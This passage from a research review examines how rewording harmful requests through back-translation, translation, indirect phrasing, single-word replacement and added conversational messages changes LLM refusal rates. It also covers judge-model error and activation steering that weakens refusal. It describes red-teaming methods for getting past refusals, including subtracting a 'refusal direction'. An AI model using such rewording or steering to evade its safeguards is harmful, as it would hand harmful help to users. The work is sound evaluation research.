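where F is the expected flip rate and d is the change in the unsafe rate that the tester wants to be able to detect. The two constants correspond to a threshold of 0.05 and an 80% chance of detection. With a flip rate of 7%, detecting a change of 3 percentage points takes about 600 requests, more than most harmful-request benchmarks contain.

The formula also assumes that the requests are independent. Ten near-identical requests about one topic provide less information than ten unrelated ones. In one of Kotawala's analyses, four of nine comparisons between models lacked enough questions to meet the target. When the calculation treated questions on the same subject as related, the number rose to six.

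### Why a union rate needs its own control

Adding a wording can raise the union rate or leave it the same, but can never lower it, because one unsafe response is enough for a request to count. This is true even if the added "wording" is an exact copy of the original. If each attempt has a probability p of producing an unsafe response, and attempts are independent, the probability of at least one in K attempts is

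1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that a 1% chance of success per attempt becomes about a 60% chance of at least one success over 90 attempts. They also sent Llama 2 7B 50 harmful requests, each repeated 100 times with identical wording. A language model used as a judge found at least one harmful answer for 50% of the requests, although it had found none in the study's baseline test of the same requests.

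Counting success in any of many attempts on one side of a comparison, but in a single attempt on the other, therefore exaggerates the effect of whatever changed between attempts. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined a study that gave attack methods about 50 attempts per request but tried the plain requests only once. When they tried each plain request 50 times at a high temperature, 83% succeeded at least once on Llama 2 7B. The earlier study reported 88% for its best attack on that model, though it used a different judge.

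The right control is to send the original wording as many times as there are wordings in the union, with the same settings and the same judge. A test with one original and four rewordings needs five runs of the original. Only the amount by which the union over wordings exceeds the union over repeats can be due to wording. Zhou and colleagues ran this kind of control, with five repeats at temperature 0. Testing a product that runs at a higher temperature requires repeating the control at that temperature.

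Zhou and colleagues offer a second argument against chance. If the five wordings had failed independently of one another, the union rates would have been 26% to 58%, but they were 12% to 28%. Some requests therefore tend to fail in several wordings. The repeated runs are stronger evidence against chance, because random failures concentrated in a few borderline requests would also produce a low union rate.

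A tester can't use McNemar's test to compare the union over wordings with the original wording alone, because the union includes the original response and so no request can move from unsafe to safe. Zhou and colleagues instead report the share of requests that become unsafe, with a confidence interval. A tester could also use McNemar's test to compare the union over wordings with the union over an equal number of repeats, since changes between those two can go either way.

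A union also accumulates the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly labels 1% of safe responses as unsafe, and its mistakes are independent, it will wrongly flag 4.9% of requests with five safe responses each. Repeating the original wording reveals this inflation only if the judge makes such mistakes equally often on responses to the rewordings.

### Checking the judge against people

The simplest way to judge responses is to search them for stock refusal phrases and count any response without one as a successful attack. Nguyen and colleagues compared this method with a language model that scored how specific and convincing each answer was. For harmful requests translated into languages that models know poorly, the attack success rate was 96.0% with the phrase list and 2.7% with the model judge. Many responses contained no refusal phrase because they didn't address the request. For one of the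 three models tested, 31 of the 50 responses the researchers reviewed merely translated the request back into English.

Zhou and colleagues chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as their judge partly because its developer made none of the models under test. They gave the judge the original request alongside each response. One person then labeled 185 of the responses for refusal and unsafe compliance without seeing the judge's answers.

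Researchers usually report such agreement as Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of matching labels and pₑ is the share that would match by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Zhou and colleagues found a kappa of 0.86 for unsafe compliance and 0.91 for refusal. When they had GPT-4o judge 250 responses, it gave the same unsafe-compliance label as Claude for 95.2% of them, but kappa was only 0.67. Each judge labeled about 8% of the responses as unsafe, and two judges who did that at random would agree about 85% of the time.

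Kappa doesn't show which way the errors go. In *SARSteer* (2025), people and a judge model labeled the same 500 responses:

| | Judge: safe | Judge: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **People: safe** | 271 | 43 |
| **People: unsafe** | 3 | 183 |

Kappa between the judge's labels and people's labels is 0.81, which researchers generally consider high. But in 43 of the 46 disagreements, the judge labeled a safe response unsafe. As a result, the judge labeled 45.2% of responses unsafe, compared with 37.2% for people.

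Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula that corrects for such errors. If the judge recognizes a share s of the unsafe responses and a share t of the safe ones, and labels a share p of all responses as unsafe, the estimated true rate is

θ = (p + t − 1) / (s + t − 1)

In the table above, s is 183/186 (98.4%) and t is 271/314 (86.3%). If this judge labeled 20% of a new set of responses as unsafe, the corrected rate would be 7.4%. The lower the true rate, the more the result depends on how often the judge mislabels safe responses.

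The correction is only as accurate as the estimates of s and t. Lee and colleagues also derive a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty from the human-labeled sample. In one of their examples, with a less accurate judge, a tester needs about 200 human-labeled responses to narrow the interval to 10 percentage points, however many responses the judge labels. Human annotators also make mistakes, and *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows that these mistakes carry over into the judge's estimated error rates. Zhou and colleagues used a single annotator, so they had no second set of human labels to reveal these mistakes.

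Judge errors do the most damage to a study of rewording when they differ between wordings. If s and t are the same for both wordings, the judge will on average understate the difference between them, but if s and t vary, the judge can create a difference that doesn't exist. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true unsafe rate of 50%, and the judge labels 80% of each system's responses correctly. The judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each system, so the measured rates are 46% and 60%. The same could happen with two wordings if one of them tends to produce vaguer or more rambling answers. Zhou and colleagues checked agreement separately by language and found kappas for unsafe compliance of 0.92 for English, 0.82 for Chinese and 0.81 for mixed text. This is reassuring about language, but the paper gives no separate figures for the different English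 wordings.

A judge can also label identical responses differently. At temperature 0, Qwen 2.5 7B gave exactly the same response in all five runs for 154 of Larsen's prompts, but the judge's labels differed across runs for 9 of them.

### How the judge's instructions affect the result

A judge model's labels can change when its instructions are reworded. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Xinran Zhang (2026) collected responses from six models to 400 HarmBench requests and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge them under 12 sets of instructions. All 12 defined harm the same way, but they differed in whether the judge assessed a response claim by claim or as a whole, and in whether they described the judge as an expert. Each of the four combinations had three wordings.

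DeepSeek V3's harmful rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% across the 12 versions, although its responses never changed. Most of this range came from phrasing, since the rate varied by 20.1 percentage points among three versions that differed only in wording. GPT-4.1's rate varied by just 2.1 points across all 12.

The harmful rate varied by 39.6 points for copyright requests, which made up a quarter of the set, and by at most 5.4 points for any other category. Whether a loose paraphrase of a protected text counts as harmful is a matter of interpretation, so small changes in the instructions can change the verdict. Leaving out copyright requests, or reporting them separately, would probably remove much of this instability.

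Without human labels, Zhang couldn't determine which version was most accurate. A tester comparing two wordings of a request should at least use the same judge instructions for both. The measured difference may still depend on those instructions, because a stricter judge may count borderline answers that a more lenient one doesn't, and one wording may produce more borderline answers than the other. Repeating the labeling with a few differently phrased judge instructions would show whether the difference persists.

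Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, compared how much the scoring method and the test prompts affect a model's unsafe rate. They generated responses from 13 open models once for the prompts in five safety benchmarks, then scored every response with each benchmark's scorer, meaning its judge model, instructions, scale and threshold. Swapping the scorer changed a model's unsafe rate more than swapping the prompts did, with a median standard deviation of 0.155 compared with 0.099. However, the scorer had the larger effect for only 8 of the 13 models, and the researchers call the result suggestive. The prompt sets also contained different requests, not rewordings of the same ones, so the comparison doesn't show whether the scorer matters more than the phrasing of a request.

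Some scorers gave very different results for the same responses. One benchmark's scorer labeled 97.4% of the responses to that benchmark's prompts as unsafe. Another benchmark's scorer, which required specific harmful details, labeled about 12% of them as unsafe.

The definition of failure can also change how models compare. In Broadwater's tests at temperature 0, Gemma 3N E4B failed 4.3 times as often as GPT-OSS 20B when only harmful responses counted as failures. The ratio rose to 11.4 when other non-refusals also counted, and fell to 2.5 when incoherent text counted too.

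### What a report should state

A reader can judge a claimed effect of rewording only if the report includes:

- the exact text of every wording, how the tester produced it, and how often the rewordings keep the original intent;
- the model versions, system prompt, temperature, limit on response length and number of runs per wording;
- how often labels changed when the tester repeated the original wording;
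- the number of requests that changed in each direction, the statistical test, and the number of tests;
- the number of wordings behind any union rate, with the union over the same number of repeats beside it;
- the judge's model, version, settings and full instructions, including the threshold for "unsafe", which Khan and Hadfield-Menell recommend publishing with every safety score;
- the judge's errors in each direction compared with human labels, separately for each wording, and the number of people who supplied those labels.

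## What back-translation and ordinary paraphrase do to refusal

On average, back-translating a harmful request barely changes how often a model refuses it, but the response to some requests depends on the wording. Most of the evidence for both findings comes from Zhou and colleagues. They took 370 requests from HarmBench and AdvBench, with 100 each about physical harm, cyber-abuse, and fraud or deception, and 70 about violent wrongdoing. They sent each request to five models at temperature 0 in five wordings: the original, a back-translation, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged all 9,250 responses.

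### The average effect of back-translation

| Model | Refusal, original | Refusal, back-translation | Unsafe, original | Unsafe, back-translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 89.2% | 87.6% | 7.6% | 7.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90.8% | 88.4% | 5.4% | 7.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.0% | 77.8% | 15.1% | 13.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.4% | 71.6% | 14.9% | 14.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.3% | 78.9% | 18.9% | 13.8% |

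The refusal rate fell in three models and rose in two, by no more than 2.4 percentage points in any of them. Unsafe compliance fell in four models and rose in GPT-4o, from 20 requests to 26, but that rise was not statistically significant. DeepSeek-V3 had the largest fall, from 70 requests to 51. The paper reports five significant decreases among its 20 comparisons but doesn't identify all of them, so it is unclear whether DeepSeek-V3's was one. The tests could detect only lopsided changes, so most models could still have a real effect of a few points in either direction.

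Where refusals became less common, harmful answers mostly did not replace them. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, back-translation led to 8 fewer refusals and 7 fewer unsafe answers, so about 15 more responses were neither refusals nor unsafe. Assuming no response was labeled both a refusal and unsafe, the share that was neither grew in all five models.

Unsafe compliance may have fallen partly because some requests lost their harmful meaning in translation. According to the judge, about 30 of the 370 back-translations (8.1%) did not preserve the original request. That is more than the change in the number of unsafe answers for any model in the table. The paper doesn't give separate rates for the faithful back-translations, so it doesn't show how much this contributed.

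The other three rewordings had larger effects, mostly lowering unsafe compliance. Indirect questions cut DeepSeek-V3's unsafe compliance from 18.9% to 6.8% and raised its refusal rate from 77.3% to 85.7%. Mixing English and Chinese cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's unsafe compliance from 14.9% to 6.5%, although the model also refused less often. Chinese translation raised GPT-4o-mini's unsafe compliance from 7.6% to 13.5%, the only significant increase. None of the four rewordings raised unsafe compliance in every model.

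Earlier research on translation found far larger effects. Yong and colleagues reported in 2023 that translating AdvBench requests into languages with little written material online got past GPT-4's safeguards about 79% of the time. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the results differ because developers have since made models safer on translated requests, and because the earlier attack studies didn't check whether the translations kept the harmful intent. The choice of language probably matters too, since models are trained on far more text in Chinese than in the languages of the 2023 study.

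### Requests that became unsafe in some wording

The results look different when the five wordings of each request are considered together. In the table below, the "highest single rate" is the model's highest unsafe rate for any one wording. The newly unsafe share and the union rate cover all four rewordings, including the two that contain Chinese.

| Model | Unsafe, original | Highest single rate | Union rate | Newly unsafe share (95% interval) |
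|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6% | 13.5% | 16.8% | 9.2% (6.7–12.6%) |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 7.0% | 12.4% | 7.0% (4.8–10.1%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% | 15.1% | 20.5% | 5.4% (3.5–8.2%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9% | 14.9% | 27.8% | 13.0% (9.9–16.8%) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9% | 20.0% | 25.1% | 6.2% (4.2–9.2%) |

Depending on the model, 5.4% to 13.0% of requests got a safe response in the original wording but an unsafe one in at least one rewording. The share of requests that got an unsafe response in any wording, including the original, was 1.3 to 2.3 times the share for the original wording alone.

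Zhou and colleagues emphasize that the union rate also exceeds the highest rate for any single wording, by 3.3 to 12.9 points, and that the confidence intervals for this gap exclude zero in all five models. The size of the gap is more informative than the exclusion of zero, because extra wordings can never lower a union rate.

A tester with a limited budget needs to know how many of these cases a smaller set of wordings would find. The researchers calculated this for every possible choice from the five and averaged the results across models:

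| Wordings tested | Share of the unsafe cases found |
|---|---|
| 1 | 53% |
| 2 | 73% |
| 3 | 85% |
| 4 | 93% |
| 5 | 100% |

On average across the five wordings, a single wording found between 37% of the cases (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and 68% (Gemini 2.5 Flash). The original wording, which a benchmark would use, found between 43% (GPT-4o) and 75% (DeepSeek-V3), with an average of 58%, calculated by dividing each model's original rate by its union rate.

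The last row is 100% by definition. A sixth wording would probably reveal more unsafe cases and lower all the other percentages, so the researchers describe the table as a measure of how much these five wordings overlap, not as a guide to how many wordings a test needs.

Rewording changed whether a model refused for more requests than it changed whether the model gave an unsafe answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 38.6% of requests (143) in some wordings but not in others. The share was 29.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 23.5% for DeepSeek-V3, and 15% to 18% for the two GPT models. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered only 103 requests unsafely in at least one wording, so for at least 40 of the 143 it never gave usable harmful content.

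The models with the highest unsafe rates on the original wording also had the largest mixed shares. Zhou and colleagues tentatively conclude from this that testing only one wording understates the risk most for models whose risk is already high. The newly unsafe shares don't fit that pattern. DeepSeek-V3 had the highest unsafe rate on the original wording but the second-lowest newly unsafe share, and GPT-4o-mini had the second-lowest unsafe rate but the second-highest newly unsafe share.

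### How both results can hold

An average can stay still while many individual responses change, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. GPT-4o-mini's responses to the indirect questions are an example. The paper's percentages imply these counts:

| | Indirect question: safe | Indirect question: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Original wording: safe** | 327 | 15 |
| **Original wording: unsafe** | 12 | 16 |

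The number of unsafe answers rose from 28 to 31, an increase of 0.8 percentage points, but the label changed for 27 requests.

The second reason is that different rewordings affect different requests. Gemini 2.5 Pro is the clearest example. None of the four rewordings produced more unsafe answers than the original wording, and three produced about half as many. With the indirect questions, 45 requests went from an unsafe answer to a safe one, and 17 went the other way. Across all four rewordings, 48 requests went from a safe answer to an unsafe one.

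The average estimates how often a model will comply unsafely if every user phrases requests in a particular way, so a company needs it to find out whether back-translated prompts are unusually dangerous. A company worried about persistent users needs the union rate, which estimates how many requests someone could get answered by trying all five phrasings.

The reason rewording changes the response to particular requests is less clear. One plausible explanation is that a model is almost equally likely to refuse or answer some requests, so almost any rewording can change the response in either direction. This would fit the small average effects and the finding that the same kinds of rewording led the models to refuse some harmless requests they had answered before. Zhou and colleagues make no claim about which rewordings will change the response to which requests.

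### How much of this is due to phrasing

The newly unsafe shares don't measure the effect of back-translation alone, because they also include the effect of changing the language. For GPT-4o-mini, 24 of the 34 newly unsafe requests were unsafe in Chinese translation, and at most 10 became unsafe only in one or more of the other three rewordings. The paper doesn't report how many requests became unsafe with back-translation alone. For GPT-4o, the published totals put that number between 6 and 26, or 1.6% to 7.0% of the requests. Testers interested only in English phrasing should expect a smaller effect than the headline figures suggest.

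Rewordings that changed a request's meaning account for little of the union rates. When Zhou and colleagues counted only the rewordings that the judge considered faithful, Gemini 2.5 Pro's union rate fell from 27.8% to 25.9%, and the rates for GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 didn't change. In the mixed-method study described earlier, by contrast, only 28.2% of the rewordings behind apparent failures had kept the harmful intent. The judging method may account for part of the difference. Zhou and colleagues' judge saw the original request beside each response and marked the response unsafe only if it helped with that request, so it would not usually have counted a useful answer to a rewording that had become harmless.

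Random variation is also an unlikely explanation, at least for GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, since five repeats of the original wording produced no newly unsafe requests. The researchers didn't run this check on the other three models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had by far the largest gap.

Errors by the judge are harder to rule out because they add up across rewordings. If Claude wrongly marked a random 2% of safe responses as unsafe, about 8% of the safe requests would appear to become unsafe in at least one of four rewordings, which is within the range the study reports.

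The repeated runs are evidence against random labeling errors, but not against errors that are more common on responses to the reworded prompts, since those responses may be harder to label than plain refusals. Having several people check the newly unsafe responses would settle whether they were labeled correctly.

Other features of the design probably make the figures too low. Three of the four rewordings relied on the same translation software, so they may be more alike than paraphrases from different sources. A more varied set could reveal more unsafe cases. The shared software doesn't seem to be responsible for the whole effect, because the indirect questions were written by a language model and on their own made 4.6% of requests newly unsafe for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 4.1% for GPT-4o-mini and 1.1% for DeepSeek-V3.

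The limit of 256 tokens per response, or roughly 200 words, may also have cut off some answers before they reached any harmful detail. If some wordings lead to longer introductions than others, the limit distorts the comparison between wordings.

Finally, the developers have replaced all five models with ones that have had different safety training. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 date from 2024, and the two Gemini models from 2025.

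### Requests that a model has already refused

*Prompt Injection Evaluations* (Heverin, 2026) also found a high average refusal rate alongside failures on many individual requests. Heverin wrote requests for malicious software and related text and kept those that the model under test refused, which left 66 base prompts for GPT-4.1 and 65 for GPT-4o. Each base prompt had 25 variations, which changed the role assigned to the model, the amount of detail requested, the limits on the answer, the use of hypothetical framing, or the level of abstraction. Heverin labeled the responses by hand.

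| | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Variations refused | 94.72% | 95.63% |
| Partial compliance | 1.70% | 0.98% |
| Full compliance | 3.58% | 3.38% |
| Base prompts with at least one failure | 31.8% | 27.7% |

Partial compliance here means the model declined but still gave meaningful information about what the user wanted. Both partial and full compliance count as failures.

Most base prompts were refused under all 25 variations, and the failures were concentrated in the remaining minority. If every variation had had the same 5.28% chance of failing with GPT-4.1, about 74% of the base prompts would have failed at least once. Only 31.8% did, and those 21 base prompts accounted for all 87 failures. GPT-4o's results were similar, with 71 failures from 18 base prompts.

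To express this instability as a single number, Heverin uses entropy, a standard measure of how mixed a set of outcomes is:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

In this formula, p is the share of responses in each of three categories (refusal, partial compliance and full compliance), and the sum is over all three. H is 0 if every response falls into the same category and about 1.58 if the three are equally common. H was 0.346 for GPT-4.1 and 0.293 for GPT-4o. Most of the difference comes from GPT-4.1's higher rate of partial compliance.

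The type of variation made little difference. On a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association), its association with the outcome was 0.088 for GPT-4.1 and 0.079 for GPT-4o. The content requested appeared to matter more. Requests for ransomware text failed in 24.0% of variations with GPT-4.1 and 16.0% with GPT-4o, whereas requests for malware code never failed. But this comparison could rest on very few requests. The paper doesn't state how many base prompts there were of each type, and 4 failures among the 25 variations of a single prompt would produce the 16.0% rate.

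Heverin's "about a third" is much higher than the newly unsafe shares that Zhou and colleagues found, but the two studies don't conflict. Heverin gave each request 25 further chances to fail instead of four, and counted partial compliance. The variations also changed more than the phrasing. A high-level description provides less than the full text, and a model may reasonably give the description but refuse to write the full text. Heverin's study includes no check of whether the variations kept the original intent.

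Choosing only refused prompts also biases the result, because none of them could move from compliance to refusal. The design therefore can't show whether changes in the two directions would have balanced out. Some of the prompts may have been borderline cases that the model happened to refuse on the first try. Heverin doesn't describe repeating the unchanged prompts, which would have shown how many the model would answer without any rewording. The figure of about a third is best read as an upper estimate of how many refusals plain rewording would undo in these two models.

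### Changing the conversation around a request

*StabilityBench* (Kondrup, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but mainly varied the conversation around the request rather than the request itself. One test added simulated earlier messages that hint at the user's first language, education or manner of speaking. Another added a distracting message, such as "Are you sure?", before or after the request. Both tests used 100 randomly chosen StrongREJECT requests and a temperature of 0.7.

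Their main measure, the degradation rate, is the share of requests handled correctly at first that the model then handled incorrectly:

D = (requests that went from correct to incorrect) / (requests that were correct at first)

The rate ranged from 2.5% to 12.5% with the simulated users and was as high as 12.5% with the distracting messages. Safety was the more stable area in this study, since the simulated users caused degradation of over 17% on a benchmark of health questions.

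The denominator for these rates excludes requests that the model got wrong at the start, while newly unsafe shares are percentages of all requests, so the two aren't directly comparable. With the same denominator, the newly unsafe shares from Zhou and colleagues become 6.4% to 15.2%. These shares still count a request as unsafe if any of its four rewordings fails, so they would tend to be higher than the rate for a single change.

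The StrongREJECT result is less certain than the others in the paper. GPT-4o-mini, used as a judge, found that at least 93% of the altered versions on the other three benchmarks still posed the same task, but only 35% on StrongREJECT. Kondrup and colleagues attribute this partly to the judge refusing to assess harmful text. The judge could also match every altered version to its original when given a pool of requests to choose from. The true figure is therefore probably higher than 35%, but nobody has measured it.

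The other problem is that sampling at temperature 0.7 is random, so some responses would have changed even if the conversation had stayed the same. The researchers averaged their results over five runs, which makes the rates more precise but doesn't remove these random changes. They don't report how often responses to the unaltered requests changed between runs, so it's unclear how much of the 2.5% to 12.5% is due to the added messages.

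### What recent system cards report

A system card is a testing and safety report that a developer publishes with a new model. In two prominent cards from September 2026, the sections on harmful requests and jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's refusals) include no refusal rates for different wordings of the same request.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that the model responded harmlessly to harmful prompts 94.67% of the time without a system prompt, and 99.53% of the time with the system prompt from the company's consumer app. Both figures pool prompts from 16 policy areas and seven languages. Pooled rates, like the averages in the study by Zhou and colleagues, can't show whether the model treats two wordings of the same request alike.

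The card contains one observation about framing. Anthropic's policy experts read transcripts of longer conversations and found that the model was slightly more willing than an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, to speak as an extremist when the user presented the request as an academic or historical exercise. The card doesn't give a rate.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a measure that resembles a union rate. An automated attacker tries n times to get harmful help, and the model succeeds only if it avoids unsafe assistance every time. Subtracting the success rate from 100% gives the share of cases with at least one unsafe response. However, the attacker converses with the model over several turns and adjusts its strategy to the answers, so the score measures resistance to a persistent adversary. A model could score poorly and still respond consistently to plain paraphrases.

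Testing a current model for that consistency would take little work. Zhou and colleagues have released their dataset of 1,850 prompts, and repeating their noise check would take another 1,850 runs.

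## What replacing a single word does

Back-translation can change the grammar and many words at once, so it doesn't show which change caused a flip. Replacing only one word narrows down the cause. Zhang and colleagues did this with eight open models of 0.8B to 27B parameters: five sizes of Qwen3.5, plus Llama-3.2-3B, Gemma-4-E2B and Phi-4-mini.

The researchers took prompts that a model had refused and, in each one, replaced the word that pushed the model most strongly toward refusal. Each model then answered both versions ten times at temperature 1.0, and a judge model labeled every response. The results below therefore show how the share of refusals changed, not how many prompts went from refused to answered.

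### Results for harmful and harmless prompts

| Prompts | Change | Fall in refusal across the eight models |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless (OR-Bench) | Word with the strongest pull replaced | 3 to 28 points |
| Harmless (OR-Bench) | Neutral word replaced | At most 2 points |
| Harmful (OR-Bench) | Word with the strongest pull replaced | 8 to 23 points |
| Harmful (XSTest) | Word with the strongest pull replaced | 16 to 31 points |

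Replacing a neutral word serves as a control. The researchers chose prompts that the models had refused, so refusals might have fallen on a second attempt even if the wording hadn't changed. Any edit, whatever the word, might also have made refusal less likely. On the harmless prompts, replacing a neutral word had no detectable effect in any model, which largely rules out both explanations. The published results for harmful prompts don't include this control.

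Removing the original word mattered more than which synonym replaced it. In a separate run on harmless prompts, a synonym picked at random from a list of milder candidates lowered refusal by 4 to 24 points. Picking the candidate that pushed the model least toward refusal lowered it by a further 2 to 8 points.

Some of the effect may come from changes in meaning, since the two models that checked the rewordings rejected many of those for harmful prompts. Among the harmful pairs that both models accepted, refusal fell by 1 to 10 points, compared with 8 to 23 across all such pairs. For harmless prompts, it fell by 2 to 16 points. The smaller effect for harmful prompts could mean that many of the rejected rewordings had softened the request, and that models were right to refuse them less often. It could also mean that the words that most affect refusal are the hardest to replace without changing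 the meaning. Either way, 1 to 10 points is the better estimate for harmful prompts whose meaning stays the same.

To avoid the problem of finding synonyms, researchers in another experiment added an unrelated word associated with harm to the end of 130 harmful prompts that all eight models had answered at least some of the time. Refusal rose by 10 to 49 points, depending on the model. In an earlier version of the test, they asked Qwen3.5-4B, in a separate chat, to name the word that someone had inserted by accident. Even for prompts where it could reliably identify the word, adding one at the end raised refusal by 33 points.

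This doesn't prove that the model ignored the meaning of the prompt. In a related test on harmless prompts, the model treated the added word as part of the request in 98.6% of its refusals. A model that takes a stray word as a clue to what the user wants may be misreading the prompt, but it is still responding to more than that word.

### Why refusal fell further than harm rose

Replacing a word in the harmful OR-Bench prompts raised the share of harmful responses, as classified by the guard model GuardReasoner-8B, by at most 4 percentage points. In Qwen3.5-4B, for example, the refusal rate fell by 11.4 points, while the share of harmful responses rose from 0.2% to 1.2%. In every model, the rise in harmful responses was at most about 18% of the fall in refusals.

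The definition of refusal explains part of the gap. Zhang and colleagues did not count a response as a refusal if it only warned the user or changed the subject. Li and colleagues similarly distinguish explicit non-compliance, such as "I can't help with that", from implicit non-compliance, which the reader may have to infer. If a model moves from explicit to implicit non-compliance, the refusal rate falls but the user still gets no help.

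A response that declines and then answers anyway counts as a refusal. If a rewording removes the declining sentence but leaves the rest unchanged, the refusal rate falls while the share of harmful responses stays the same. This matters most for models that often gave harmful responses to the original wording. Qwen3.5-0.8B had the highest share of the eight models, with 24.1% of its responses to the original wording being harmful.

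A third reason is that some of the rewordings asked for something milder. Answering a milder request in full, instead of refusing, may do no additional harm.

Using different judges for refusal and harm doesn't by itself explain the gap. GuardReasoner-8B also labeled refusals, and by its count refusal fell by 7 to 23 points, almost the same as in the main results. The paper doesn't break down what replaced the lost refusals, but it lists a separate count of refusals followed by compliance as one of the next checks to make.

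### Finding a direction from matched words

To explain these effects, the researchers examined the models' activations. An activation is the long list of numbers that a layer produces for each token. It can be pictured as a point in a space with many dimensions, and a change in it as an arrow with a length and a direction.

Chat software wraps a user's message in a template, so a few formatting tokens separate the message from the reply. Zhang and colleagues recorded activations at the last two of these tokens. At that point the model has processed the whole prompt but has not yet begun its answer.

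They combined 96 prompts with 24 pairs of words, which gives 2,304 combinations. Each pair consisted of a word associated with harm and a neutral word of similar length, such as "bomb" and "garden". For each combination, they added first one word and then the other to the end of the prompt, and subtracted one activation from the other:

D = h(prompt + harm word) − h(prompt + neutral word)

Here h is the activation and D is the shift that the harm word causes. The subtraction cancels whatever the two versions have in common, including the effect of adding any word at all. The researchers then split each shift into four parts:

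D = μ + A + B + I

μ is the average shift over all combinations. A is the extra shift typical of the particular prompt, B is the extra shift typical of the particular word pair, and I is whatever remains. The following invented example uses a single number for each shift, where a real one has a number for every dimension.

| | Word pair 1 | Word pair 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prompt 1** | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
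| **Prompt 2** | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |
| **Average** | 5 | 3 | 4 |

The average shift μ is 4. Prompt 1 averages 0.5 above this and word pair 1 averages 1 above it, so the shift of 6 in the first cell is 4 + 0.5 + 1, plus a remainder of 0.5. Because every prompt appears with every word pair, averaging over the grid cancels the effects specific to individual prompts and word pairs.

In Qwen3.5-4B, μ accounted for 30% of the total squared size of the shifts, and differences between words accounted for 15%. Different harm words thus pushed the activation in much the same direction. For 21 of the 24 words, the average shift had a cosine similarity of at least 0.82 with μ, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means at right angles. The other three were weapon words, including "bomb", and had the weakest effect on refusal.

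A direction fitted to certain prompts and words might not apply to others, so the researchers refitted it on part of the grid and tested it on combinations where both the prompt and the word were new. In 95% of these, the harm word moved the activation the expected way. Larger shifts tended to come with larger increases in refusal (rank correlation 0.65, after adjusting for the average effect of each prompt and word).

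Any word can be scored by how far it moves the activation along the same direction. A scan of 71,583 words in Qwen3.5-4B put sexual terms, slurs and terms for violent crimes at the end associated with refusal, ahead of words about weapons or hacking. But the ranking depended on the prompts. "Bomb" outranked 97% of words when added to harmless prompts that the model tended to refuse, but only 70% when added to ordinary ones. Rankings also differed between models, so a list of sensitive words from one model is only a rough guide to another, although 60 words were in the top 1% for all eight models.

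### Testing whether the direction affects refusal

A correlation can't show that the shift causes refusal, since both might result from something else in the prompt. Zhang and colleagues therefore changed the activations without changing the text. If the direction helps cause refusal, adding the average shift should make refusal more likely, and subtracting it should make it less likely.

In all eight models, adding the shift to prompts without an inserted harm word raised refusal, by 4 to 39 points. Subtracting it from prompts with an inserted harm word lowered refusal in every model, by 9 to 28 points, which undid 41% to 92% of the increase the word had caused. Smaller changes had smaller effects.

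Any change to a model's activations might affect its answers, so the researchers also tried changes of the same size in random directions. These moved refusal by at most 2 points. The real direction still had a larger effect on refusal when the researchers enlarged the random changes enough to alter the model's predictions on harmless prompts as much as the real change did.

The direction also helps explain the synonym results. On the harmless prompts, replacing the word with the strongest pull moved the activation away from refusal much further than replacing a neutral word did. Refusal tended to fall more on prompts where the activation moved further, with correlations of 0.31 to 0.80 across models.

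Changing the direction affected whether the model complied as well as how it phrased its response. In a test on Qwen3.5-4B, subtracting part of the shift lowered refusal by 8.0 points and raised substantive compliance by 7.2 points. On standard benchmarks, the same model mostly became less likely to refuse harmless prompts. With the largest change tested, refusal fell by 21.5 points on harmless OR-Bench prompts but by only 4.1 points on harmful ones. This suggests that the direction captures a sensitivity to certain words, which adds to whatever else makes the model refuse.

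### Late layers turn the word into a refusal

Each layer of a language model has two main parts. One moves information between tokens, often through a mechanism called attention. The other, an MLP, processes the information at each token separately. One simple explanation for word sensitivity would be that the model pays too much attention to alarming words, and Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work that explained over-refusal this way.

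In Qwen3.5-4B, the only model whose mechanism they examined in this detail, they found instead that tokens at the end of the prompt attended no more to harm words than to neutral ones. At the inserted word's position, 70% to 88% of the activation difference was specific to that word, and the difference hardly predicted refusal. The shift shared across words became dominant only at the end of the prompt, from about layer 12 of 32. MLPs contributed 73% of the movement along the refusal direction, nearly all from layer 18 onward, while direct attention to the word contributed 1%.

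The model thus seems to process the word first and convert it into a push toward refusal later. An MLP can only use information that has already reached its own token, so earlier layers must have carried something about the word to the end of the prompt. The 73% describes which part of the network produced the push and doesn't show which part carried that information.

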